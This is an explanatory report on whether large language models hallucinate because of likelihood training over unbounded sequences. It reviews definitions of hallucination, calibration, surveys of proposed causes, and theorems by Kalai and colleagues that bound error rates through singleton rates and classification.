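# Do Transformers Hallucinate Because They Optimise Likelihood over Unbounded Sequences?

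## How a language model is trained and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, and it then answers questions, summarises documents or writes code by producing words that are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is false and written just as fluently and confidently. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. The term comes from psychiatry and fits only loosely, because a language model has no senses.

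In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained, the literature's term for declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

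One explanation for such answers is the training objective. A transformer, the network design behind most of these models, learns to assign high probability to its training text, in sequences of no fixed length. This objective doesn't measure whether the text is true.

### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, and gives each distinct token a number. The split can matter when a question is about individual letters. "DEEPSEEK" may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of its letters are not separate tokens. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains. It answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word contains only one.

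A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector at the current position, with weights that depend on the text. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) show an example in which the word "it" draws most heavily on "animal", the noun it refers to. A feedforward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into the network's only output, a list of next-token probabilities that add up to one.

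In autoregressive generation, a separate procedure picks a token from the list, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In an example from Stanford course slides (2025), the text so far is "So long and thanks for all". The model assigns a probability to every word from "aardvark" onwards, and the procedure picks "the". The procedure can either take the most probable token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random draws can produce different answers to the same question. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

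When a language model generates text, each token it produces, right or wrong, becomes part of the input for all later tokens, whereas in pretraining the preceding text always comes from the training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can use at once. A very short window makes some errors unavoidable. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues give such a model two openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in the same two words, so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after either opening, and likewise "his mind". If the openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Current transformers have windows of many thousands of tokens, and some reach a million.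 The window doesn't limit the length of the text, because an operator who drops the oldest tokens can let generation run on indefinitely. Generation stops when the procedure picks a special end marker or the operator cuts it off.

### The likelihood objective

A model that gives probabilities for the next token also gives a probability for any whole text. The chain rule of probability connects the two:

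$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. The rule is an identity, so it holds for any probability distribution over texts and for any length $n$, however the texts were produced. Kalai and colleagues therefore warn against blaming hallucination on word-by-word generation itself. From a purely statistical viewpoint, ignoring computation, they consider it no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time.

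Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs the model over existing text and compares its probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes of a lecture at MIT, write out token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\sum_i \log \hat p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})\right]$$

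In this formula, $p$ is the distribution that the training texts come from, $\hat p$ is the model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts $x$. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, step by step, to lower the loss. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, a lower loss means a higher probability for the training text, which is why this is called a likelihood objective. Lecture slides from Vassar (2025) explain that the correct next word is the one that occurs in the text, so nobody has to mark the right answers.

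Take the sentence "Kafka died in 1924", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives the four tokens these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Loss (minus the natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Kafka | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| died | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1924 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

If 1934 replaces 1924 and the model gives it a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00 for the last token and 10.60 for the sentence. The false sentence has a higher loss than the true one because the model gives 1934 a lower probability than 1924. Another model, trained on pages that repeat the wrong year, might give 0.20 to 1934 and 0.05 to 1924. The false sentence would then have a loss of 9.21 and the true one 10.60. Franz Kafka did die in 1924, but neither calculation uses that fact. If the training text contains the false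 sentence, a training step raises the probability of 1934 just as it would raise that of 1924 if the text contained the true sentence.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that training a news summariser to maximise the likelihood of a reference summary does not necessarily reward faithfulness to the article. A diagram by Kalai and colleagues labels next-word prediction "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness".

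Likelihood training favours true statements, but only through the training text, and only as far as that text is true and the model has captured it. Where most of the text has the right year, a model lowers its loss by giving that year a high probability, and this is how models learn so many facts. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, even treat accurate prediction of the next word as a sign of a deep grasp of knowledge. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of an error-free body of text would never produce a falsehood.

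### Base models and post-training

Common small open models are pretrained on roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026), while a full copy of Wikipedia has about 6 billion. Most of the remaining text has to come from the web, and nobody can check it piece by piece. Pretraining produces a base model, which completes documents. Given a question, it may answer or add a second question, since lists of questions also occur on the web.

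Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Huang and colleagues describe two common steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. The objective is usually still likelihood, but on text people have selected or written for the purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Developers then adjust the language model to increase its reward, which is the second model's score for the whole response.

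Only a base model is trained with the likelihood objective alone, which makes it harder to blame that objective for what a chatbot does. When a released assistant gives a false answer, it does so even after post-training, which, according to Kalai and colleagues, is partly meant to reduce hallucination.

### Two kinds of hallucination, and many definitions

In this report, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its source text does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) gives an example of each of the two main kinds. A factual hallucination contradicts the world or the training data, as when a model says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. A contextual hallucination contradicts or ignores the text in the prompt. In the paper's example, the prompt contains an article reporting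 that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, but the model's summary says that the company exceeded them. A reader needs only the article to catch this error.

Papers draw the line in different places and under different names, and some of the names clash.

| Work | Errors against the prompt or source | Errors against the world or training data |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | "Intrinsic" if the summary distorts the document, "extrinsic" if it adds to it | No separate kind; a "factual hallucination" is information missing from the document that is *true* |
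| Huang and colleagues | "Faithfulness hallucination", which also covers ignored instructions and faulty logic | "Factuality hallucination" |
| Kalai and colleagues (2025) | "Intrinsic" | "Extrinsic" |

Much of the confusion comes from the term's history. Liu and colleagues trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Work on summarisation continued to judge output against the source document. Once people began asking chatbots questions without attaching a document, output had to be judged against something else, usually facts about the world. For agents, which are models that act over many steps in a software environment, the standard can be the current state of that environment.

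This choice affects which outputs count as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call this a hallucination, while one who studies open questions might call it a true answer. Liu and colleagues want researchers to specify, for every test, what counts as the truth, how much of that truth the model has access to, and which source prevails in a conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

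The choice of definition also changes measured rates. Maynez and colleagues had people examine single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and more than 70% of the summaries contained material that the article did not support. In an example outside that count, one system wrote "2016" in a summary about the London mayoral election. The year was correct, but it counted as a hallucination under their definition because it was not in the article. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information not found in the article, were wrong. Training may have made the system more likely to add information, because the journalists' own summaries it trained on often contained true information that was not in the article.

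*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, judges a model's answers against its training data, whereas others judge them against the facts about the world. In one example, a model with training data up to September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. This answer has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. Conversely, if a document in the prompt says the 2024 games were held on Mars and the user asks what the document states, "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the games took place there.

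In judging whether likelihood training causes hallucination, it matters most how a definition treats errors in the training text. A model that repeats a popular myth hallucinates if its output is judged against the world, but not under the definition in *HalluLens*, because the myth has support in the data. A high rate of hallucination judged against the world could therefore reflect bad text rather than likelihood training. Kalai and colleagues (2025) assume in their theory that the training data contain no errors, so any false statement is also one the data do not support. This assumption rarely holds in experiments on real models, and Brunello notes that the field still lacks an agreed, measurable definition.

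### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the claims are true or the events occur. The usual example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. A weaker test compares only the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days.

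A model can be well calibrated and still lack the information needed to answer a question. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Similarly, a model with no information about a person's date of birth might spread its probability evenly over 365 days. Those probabilities are calibrated, but if the generating procedure draws one of the dates and prints it, the answer will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the reader sees a definite date with no sign of how uncertain it is.

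Base models are often well calibrated, and there is a proof that likelihood training pushes them towards calibration, but reinforcement learning can undo it. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, and Kalai and colleagues reprint the results. The base model's probabilities closely matched its rate of correct answers, while the post-trained model's matched less closely. Poor calibration in a released chatbot is therefore weak evidence about what the likelihood objective does.

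## The claim, its parts and what each part predicts

The claim that transformers hallucinate because they optimise likelihood over unbounded sequences adds two conditions to the complaint about the training objective: the sequences are unbounded, and the network is a transformer. In its strongest form, the argument is that a transformer trained to maximise likelihood learns which continuations are typical, but its training does not distinguish a true continuation from a false one that looks equally typical. On this argument, no training set can cover sequences of unbounded length, so the model eventually reaches a point where it has nothing reliable to go on. It still assigns probabilities to the next token, so the text continues, and any error becomes part of the input for everything after it.

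The argument needs three premises, and any of them could be false while the others hold:

- The likelihood premise: maximising likelihood pushes a model towards plausible falsehoods.
- The missing-bound premise: the absence of a bound on the sequences is what makes this happen.
- The architecture premise: the transformer is essential to it.

Different researchers defend different parts of the claim. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) come closest to defending all of it in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They argue that likelihood training rewards local coherence over logic, that no model can be right about every open-ended question, and that attention works less well in long contexts. But they state that their impossibility theorems also hold for recurrent networks and state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward. Those theorems therefore don't support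 the architecture premise.

The likelihood premise has a weak and a strong version. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) and Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, make the weak claim that the loss does not measure truth. This alone doesn't explain hallucination, because a process that doesn't measure truth can still produce accurate output, as a photocopier does when it copies an accurate page. Kalai and colleagues defend the strong version, in which pretraining creates statistical pressure towards hallucination even when the training text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling because its patterns recur throughout the data, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen one often enough can't work it out from others.

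Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) are the main advocates of the architecture premise. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, they attribute hallucination to four mechanisms: generation one token at a time, self-attention, the training objective, and fine-tuning that rewards complete answers. They write that a transformer "must continue". Of these mechanisms, only self-attention is distinctive of transformers. The old trigram models also generated one word at a time, and counting word triples in a text is a way of maximising its likelihood. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) works through an impossibility argument in a toy transformer with two attention heads and a six-token vocabulary. Such an example can show how a problem might arise inside a transformer, but not that another design would avoid it.

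### How surveys classify the causes

Several surveys list causes that resemble the three premises. They include Alansari and Luqman's survey, the earlier one by Huang and colleagues, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), and Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur's *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026).

| Survey | Groups of causes | Place of the objective | Causes connected with length |
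|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Data, training, inference | Training | Attention spread thinly over long sequences; one wrong token leading to others |
| *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* | Data, model, prompt | Model, under "auto-regressive nature" | Cascading errors during generation |
| Alansari and Luqman | Six stages, from data collection to inference | Model architecture | Diffuse attention; weaker tracking of word order in long inputs; cascading errors |
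| Lamba and colleagues | Data, training, inference | Training, under "architectural biases" | Long answers without grounding; long contexts |

Two of the four surveys classify the training objective as part of the architecture. This combines the likelihood premise with the architecture premise, although a developer can train the same transformer with a different loss, or a different network with the same loss. An entry under "architecture" in these surveys is therefore poor evidence that transformers in particular cause hallucination.

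One-directional reading, in which each token's vector draws only on earlier tokens, raises a similar problem. Huang and colleagues argue that this limits how well the model captures context, and Alansari and Luqman add that a model given ambiguous input may then invent content to keep the text coherent. But the answer comes after the prompt, so every token of the answer can draw on the entire question. The restriction affects only how the network represents the earlier words of the prompt, and it doesn't apply to all transformers, since some read in both directions.

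A survey entry shows only that somebody has proposed a cause, and surveys can disagree about whether a practice increases or reduces hallucination. Lamba and colleagues list greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, among the practices that increase it. Alansari and Luqman write that greedy decoding minimises the risk, and they blame random sampling instead.

Lamba and colleagues also arrange their causes into chains of root, trigger and result. One chain covers nearly the whole claim. Its root is an architectural bias towards likely text, its trigger is long-form generation without grounding, and its result is fluent but false text. But their table lists nine other roots, including biased data, narrow fine-tuning and contradictory prompts, and they conclude that hallucinations rarely arise from one mechanism alone.

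### Four meanings of "unbounded"

The missing-bound premise is the hardest to pin down, because "unbounded" can refer to at least four things.

"Unbounded" can refer to the range of questions. Users may ask a chatbot about anything, and no finite training set contains every answer. Mohsin and colleagues mean this when they write about open-ended queries. The opposite is a task with a fixed list of options, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative.

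A second sense concerns the length of the input. The weights that attention assigns to earlier tokens add up to one, so a longer text leaves less for each token unless the scores behind the weights become more uneven. Suppose one relevant token has a score of $s$ and the other $n-1$ tokens all have a score of zero. The softmax function then gives the relevant token a weight of

$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + (n-1)}$$

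With $s = 5$, the weight is about 60% in a text of 100 tokens and 1.5% in a text of 10,000. Restoring it to 60% in the longer text would take a score of about 9.6. Mohsin and colleagues call this effect softmax crowding and give it as one reason why models make good use of only part of a nominal 128,000-token window. The formula shows a difficulty that grows with length, but a trained network can learn larger scores, so how far real models overcome it has to be measured.

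The length of the output is a separate matter, because a short question can call for a long answer. In an example from Lamba and colleagues, a model writing a biography picks "doctor" where the person was a lawyer, then invents a career consistent with that choice. Huang and colleagues argue that such errors snowball, with one wrong token leading to more. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) instead describes a roughly neutral process, in which the network neither amplifies an early deviation nor quickly corrects it. If errors snowball, the end of a long answer should be less reliable than its beginning, whereas the neutral account predicts only that the early error will persist.

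The final sense is mathematical. In the theory of language generation, a language is an infinite set of finite strings with no maximum length, and a hallucination is an output outside that set. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) points out that an algorithm can have a low hallucination rate even if a large fraction of its distinct outputs are wrong, because it can repeat the correct ones more often. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) constructs an algorithm that never stops trying new and possibly wrong strings, but the rate of these attempts falls towards zero. A system can therefore hallucinate infinitely many times and still be right almost all the time.

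Taken literally, the claim is false of real models in every sense of "unbounded" that concerns length. Developers train them on finite documents, cut to fit a finite window, and the loss is a sum over those tokens. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* even lists the finite context window as a cause of contradictions in long documents, because the model loses access to earlier text. The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues, the best formal support for the likelihood premise, assumes a finite set of possible texts.

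A more defensible version is that developers train a model on bounded text, and people then use it beyond what that text covered. They ask questions about facts that the training data lacked or rarely mentioned. They give the model long inputs, which include positions that seldom occurred in training, and Mohsin and colleagues call this positional under-training. They also request long outputs, in which the model has to continue from its own mistakes, as in exposure bias. The mathematical sense of "unbounded" has no such counterpart, because a released model produces only a finite number of finite texts.

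### What "cause" can mean

"Because" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to a necessary, sufficient or contributing cause. Without a necessary cause, there would be no hallucinations. A sufficient cause produces them whatever else is true. A contributing cause raises their rate, slightly or greatly, when everything else stays the same.

Likelihood training is not sufficient to cause hallucination, because a model that perfectly matched error-free text would never produce a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues observe that an untrained model that completes every text with "I don't know" would also never produce one. That model could be a transformer, so the architecture isn't sufficient either.

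Hallucination doesn't require a long prompt or a long answer. The wrong answers about "PGGB" came in reply to a five-word question, and two of the invented expansions were only four words long. Ackermann and Emanuilov similarly argue that explanations based on the context window can't account for hallucinations in response to short, simple prompts. Their objection applies equally to any theory that requires long inputs or long answers.

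In the surveys, "cause" mostly means "contributing cause". Reading the combined claim this way weakens it considerably, because almost any other explanation is compatible with likelihood, length and architecture each raising the hallucination rate somewhat. The premises are informative only if they come with a prediction.

### Predictions that could fail

| Premise | Prediction | Result that would count against it | What a fair test must control |
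|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bound, as length | Errors rise with length when all else is fixed | The share of false claims stays level as inputs or answers grow | Difficulty of the task and rarity of the facts |
| Missing bound, as kinds of question | Bounded tasks show no hallucinations | False answers on a task with a closed set of questions and answers | Whether the model's training was also confined to that task |
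| Likelihood | A changed objective removes hallucinations | False answers persist under the new objective | The number of correct answers, because a model that always abstains never errs |
| Architecture | Other architectures escape hallucinations | Other networks produce them at a similar rate | Training data, objective and model size |

If the premise about length is right, the share of claims that are false should rise as an answer gets longer. The total number of false claims will usually rise anyway, because longer answers contain more claims. If every claim had an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims would contain at least one error 18% of the time, and an answer with 100 claims 87% of the time, even though the last claim would be as reliable as the first. Limiting length would then reduce the number of errors but not the error rate per claim. A test of the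 prediction also has to keep the subject matter constant, since a model that has used up the well-known facts about a person may move on to obscure ones.

Alansari and Luqman report that models hallucinate less often on bounded tasks, where they have to choose from limited, predefined options. But they can still get such tasks wrong. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", an eight-letter word, even though there were only nine possible answers, from zero to eight. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that only the question was bounded, because DeepSeek-V3 learned from text about everything. The decisive test is therefore a model trained on a small, closed set of facts.

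The likelihood and architecture premises are hard to reconcile. If likelihood training is a necessary cause, replacing the objective should end hallucination. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a reply to Kalai and colleagues, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) predict instead that no change to incentives, prompting or fine-tuning can eliminate hallucination, and that only an external module that checks claims and can force the system to abstain will do so. If they are right, likelihood training is not a necessary cause, and the architecture premise rules out that version of the likelihood premise. They accept that better incentives may reduce the number of guesses, so a partial fall in hallucination would not refute them, but it would support the weaker premise that likelihood training contributes to hallucination.

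The prediction that other architectures do not hallucinate at all already looks doubtful. Alansari and Luqman write that n-gram models, which include trigram models, hallucinated too, and that readers noticed more easily because the text was often nonsense. It is still unclear whether transformers hallucinate more than other networks of similar quality.

### Rival explanations

Four other explanations compete with the claim, or at least with parts of it.

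The most familiar explanation for hallucination is that some facts are missing from the training data or rare in it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model asked about the cause of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, names the haemoglobin gene instead of the PAH gene. They attribute the error to the rarity of such specialised knowledge in training text. On this view, models should make more errors on facts that appear less often in the data, whatever the length of the text or the type of network.

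A model's capacity is also limited. Mohsin and colleagues argue that a model with finitely many parameters cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, so it has to compress them, which distorts some of them.

Misleading associations could produce errors even about facts the model has learned. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that part of the prompt can be so strongly associated with a wrong answer that it outweighs the rest of the prompt. In one example, GPT-4o relied on a shorter phrase that was more common in the training data.

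The rewards-for-guessing explanation concerns what happens after pretraining. Most tests of language models give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a developer who wants high scores will favour a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues offer this as a reason why hallucinations persist, and state that the tests do not directly cause hallucinations.

The first and last of these fit easily with the likelihood premise. Kalai and colleagues combine all three. In their account, a likelihood-trained model goes wrong on rare facts, and rewards for guessing keep later training from correcting the errors. This explanation doesn't depend on unbounded sequences or on the model being a transformer.

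## Proofs about likelihood training

The strong version of the likelihood premise rests on a proof by Kalai and colleagues, released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. Theorem numbers below follow the *Nature* version. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper proves that if a base model fits its training distribution in one specific and rather weak sense, its error rate has a lower bound that depends on how well the model's probabilities separate valid texts from errors.

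### From generating text to judging it

The plausible texts, for example statements about birthdays, form a finite set that divides into the valid texts $V$ and the errors $E$. For hallucinations, $E$ contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. The training texts come from a distribution $p$ that never produces an error, so $p(E) = 0$. The base model is another distribution $\hat p$ over the same texts. Its error rate, err, is $\hat p(E)$, the probability that a text drawn from the model is an error.

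Kalai and colleagues compare this with a yes-or-no problem, "Is it valid?" (IIV). A fair coin toss determines whether a text is drawn from $p$, which produces only valid texts, or from $E$, with every error equally likely. A classifier must then label the text as valid or invalid from the text alone. Any language model can serve as such a classifier. It accepts a text if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, where $1/|E|$ is the probability of each error in a random draw from $E$, and rejects it otherwise. The misclassification rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, is the probability that the classifier is wrong.

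Theorem 1 connects the two rates for any base model:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$$

Here $T$ is the set of accepted texts, and $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model generates them and how often they occur in the training distribution. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when falsehoods far outnumber truths, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

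The proof is short, because the classifier can go wrong in only two ways.

- It can accept an error. Each error has probability $1/(2|E|)$ in the coin-toss test, so accepting it adds that much to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. But the classifier accepts a text only if the model gives it more than $1/|E|$, so the same text adds at least twice as much to err.
- It can reject a valid text. Call the set of rejected texts $B$. Since $p$ puts no probability on errors, the valid texts in $B$ add $p(B)/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The model's own probability on $B$ is at least $p(B) - \delta$. Valid texts can use up at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, because there are no more than $|V|$ of them and each has at most $1/|E|$. Everything else the model puts on $B$ must fall on errors.

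Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

An invented town makes the terms concrete. It has 1,000 inhabitants, and the only texts are statements of the form "this person was born on that date", 1,000 of them true and 364,000 false. The training distribution produces each true statement equally often, but the training data happen to cover only 800 people. Four models could come out of this:

| Model | Probability on the 800 true statements in the data | Probability on statements about the other 200 people | Loss on new text | $\delta$ | Floor from Theorem 1 | Actual error rate |
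|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.2 | none | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.9 | 0.1, spread over all dates | 8.13 | 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| Calibrated | 0.8 | 0.2, spread over all dates | 8.09 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| Perfect predictor | 0.8 | 0.2, all on the true dates | 6.91 | 0 | none | 0 |

The perfect predictor has the lowest loss and makes no errors, but a learner could not learn it from the data, because 200 of the birthdays are missing. Of the other three models, the calibrated one has the lowest loss and the highest error rate.

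Theorem 2 extends the result to questions and answers. The ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For a birthday question the ratio is 2/364, since the correct date and an abstention both count as valid.

### Why training makes δ small

Theorem 1 would say little about likelihood training if a trained model could have a large $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues therefore show that $\delta$ is the slope of the loss in one particular direction. The lecture notes by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo write the calculation out. Multiply the probability of every accepted text by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. The loss becomes

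$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s) = \mathcal{L}(\hat p) - p(T)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(T)\bigr)$$

The middle term appears because accepted texts make up a share $p(T)$ of the training distribution and each gains $\ln s$ in log-probability. The last term is the cost of the rescaling. Differentiating at $s = 1$, where the model is still unchanged, gives

$$\left.\frac{d}{ds}\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(T) - p(T)$$

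The size of this slope is $\delta$. If it isn't zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Any network flexible enough to make this one adjustment should end up with a small $\delta$.

In the invented town, the overconfident model gives the accepted statements a total probability of 0.9, when the correct total is 0.8. Multiplying the accepted statements' probabilities by 4/9 and then rescaling the whole distribution to sum to 1 produces the calibrated model. The loss falls from 8.13 to 8.09, so the model predicts text better, but its error rate doubles. This is the clearest sense in which likelihood training can push a model towards hallucination.

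The loss in this derivation is an average over the whole distribution $p$, including texts that are missing from the training data. On the 800 statements in the data alone, the memoriser has a lower loss than the calibrated model, 6.68 against 6.91. A network fitted to its sample without restraint would therefore tend to memorise it, and a pure memoriser of error-free text never hallucinates. In the theorem, the pressure to hallucinate comes from the aim of predicting text beyond the sample. Developers do have that aim, since a model that can only recite is of little use, but it is a narrower cause than "maximising the likelihood of the training data".

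A small $\delta$ is also easy to achieve. A model that gives every text the same probability puts no text above the threshold, so it has $\delta = 0$ without having learned anything. The definition uses only one threshold, whereas stricter measures of calibration check many. This helps the argument, because the floor applies to any model that meets this weak condition. An auditor could estimate $\delta$ by comparing the fraction of texts that exceed the threshold in a sample of training texts and a sample of generated texts.

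The theorem sounds paradoxical under some other senses of "calibration". Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, count confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration, because the model's confidence does not reflect whether it is correct. The two views are compatible, because a model can have a $\delta$ of zero and still state a guess without expressing any uncertainty.

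### Facts that appear once

Theorem 1 leaves open how large the misclassification rate is. Theorem 3 answers this for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a fixed list and independently of all other answers, so no birthday gives a clue to another. Abstaining is always valid too. The bound uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of the $N$ training examples that answer a question appearing with an answer exactly once. With probability at least 99%, any learning algorithm ends up with a model for which

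$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. They also describe an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with, again with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\le\; \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt N}$$

Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 0.20, with 364 wrong dates per person and $\delta = 0$. The lower bound is then 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18, and the upper bound is 0.20 − 0.0005 + 0.0013, or about 0.20. So a calibrated model must invent at least about 18% of its responses, and a good algorithm can limit this to about 20%. The correction for sample size is larger with less data. With a million examples the lower bound drops to about 0.08, and with 10,000 it falls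 below zero and no longer implies any errors.

The algorithm that reaches the upper bound memorises every answer in its data, including those that appear once, and errs only on questions whose answers it has never seen. The proof therefore does not imply that models get wrong the facts they have seen once. Singletons matter because they indicate how many questions with unseen answers remain. Alan Turing's estimator of "missing mass", which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the same idea. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. This is because any of the 100 sightings could have come last, and that sighting would have been of a new species exactly if its species appeared only once in the notebook.

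The other step, which Kalai and colleagues set out in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, is to treat the answers missing from the training data as if they were chosen after training. This is valid because the learning algorithm receives no information about them. Whatever probabilities the model assigns for an unseen question, each answer on the list is then equally likely to be right, so the classifier built from the model has an average error rate of at least one half. Doubling one half gives one, so nearly all of the missing mass turns into errors.

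Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data doesn't remove the lower bound on hallucination either. A calibrated model abstains on a question as often as its training distribution does, and guesses the rest of the time. But writers abstain when they don't know the answer themselves, and they may well have known birthdays that the model doesn't.

The bound originated in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which considers a model that generates documents without a prompt, each containing at most one arbitrary fact. Its example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole posts of this kind will mostly make them up. If half of such posts in the data occur only once, a calibrated model should invent about half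 of those it generates. The later work added prompts and abstentions, and showed that the older bound is a special case of the link with classification.

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a pretrained model to hallucinate about systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a learner can work out the rule. They also find none for facts that recur in the data. Authors, publishers and indexes all advertise books and articles, so few titles should appear only once in the data. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The likelihood argument doesn't explain them, and Kalai and colleagues suggest instead that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical argument that contextual hallucinations must occur, since a system could check its output against the source text and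 discard what doesn't match.

Miao and Kearns have since tested the relation between singletons and hallucination in experiments, which according to Kalai and colleagues largely bear it out.

### Models that never go beyond their data

Even if calibration forces a model to hallucinate, giving up calibration prevents hallucination only in an extreme case, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. The innovation rate is the total probability it gives them.

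One direction is trivial, because a model that never innovates never hallucinates if the data contain only true statements. The other direction uses two assumptions from Kalai and Vempala: at most $K$ statements are true, and given the data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Let $U$ be the set of unseen statements. Under these assumptions, each statement in $U$ is true with probability at most $K/|U|$. So if the model gives positive probability to even one unseen statement, it hallucinates with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$. With at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, this bound is 99.9%.

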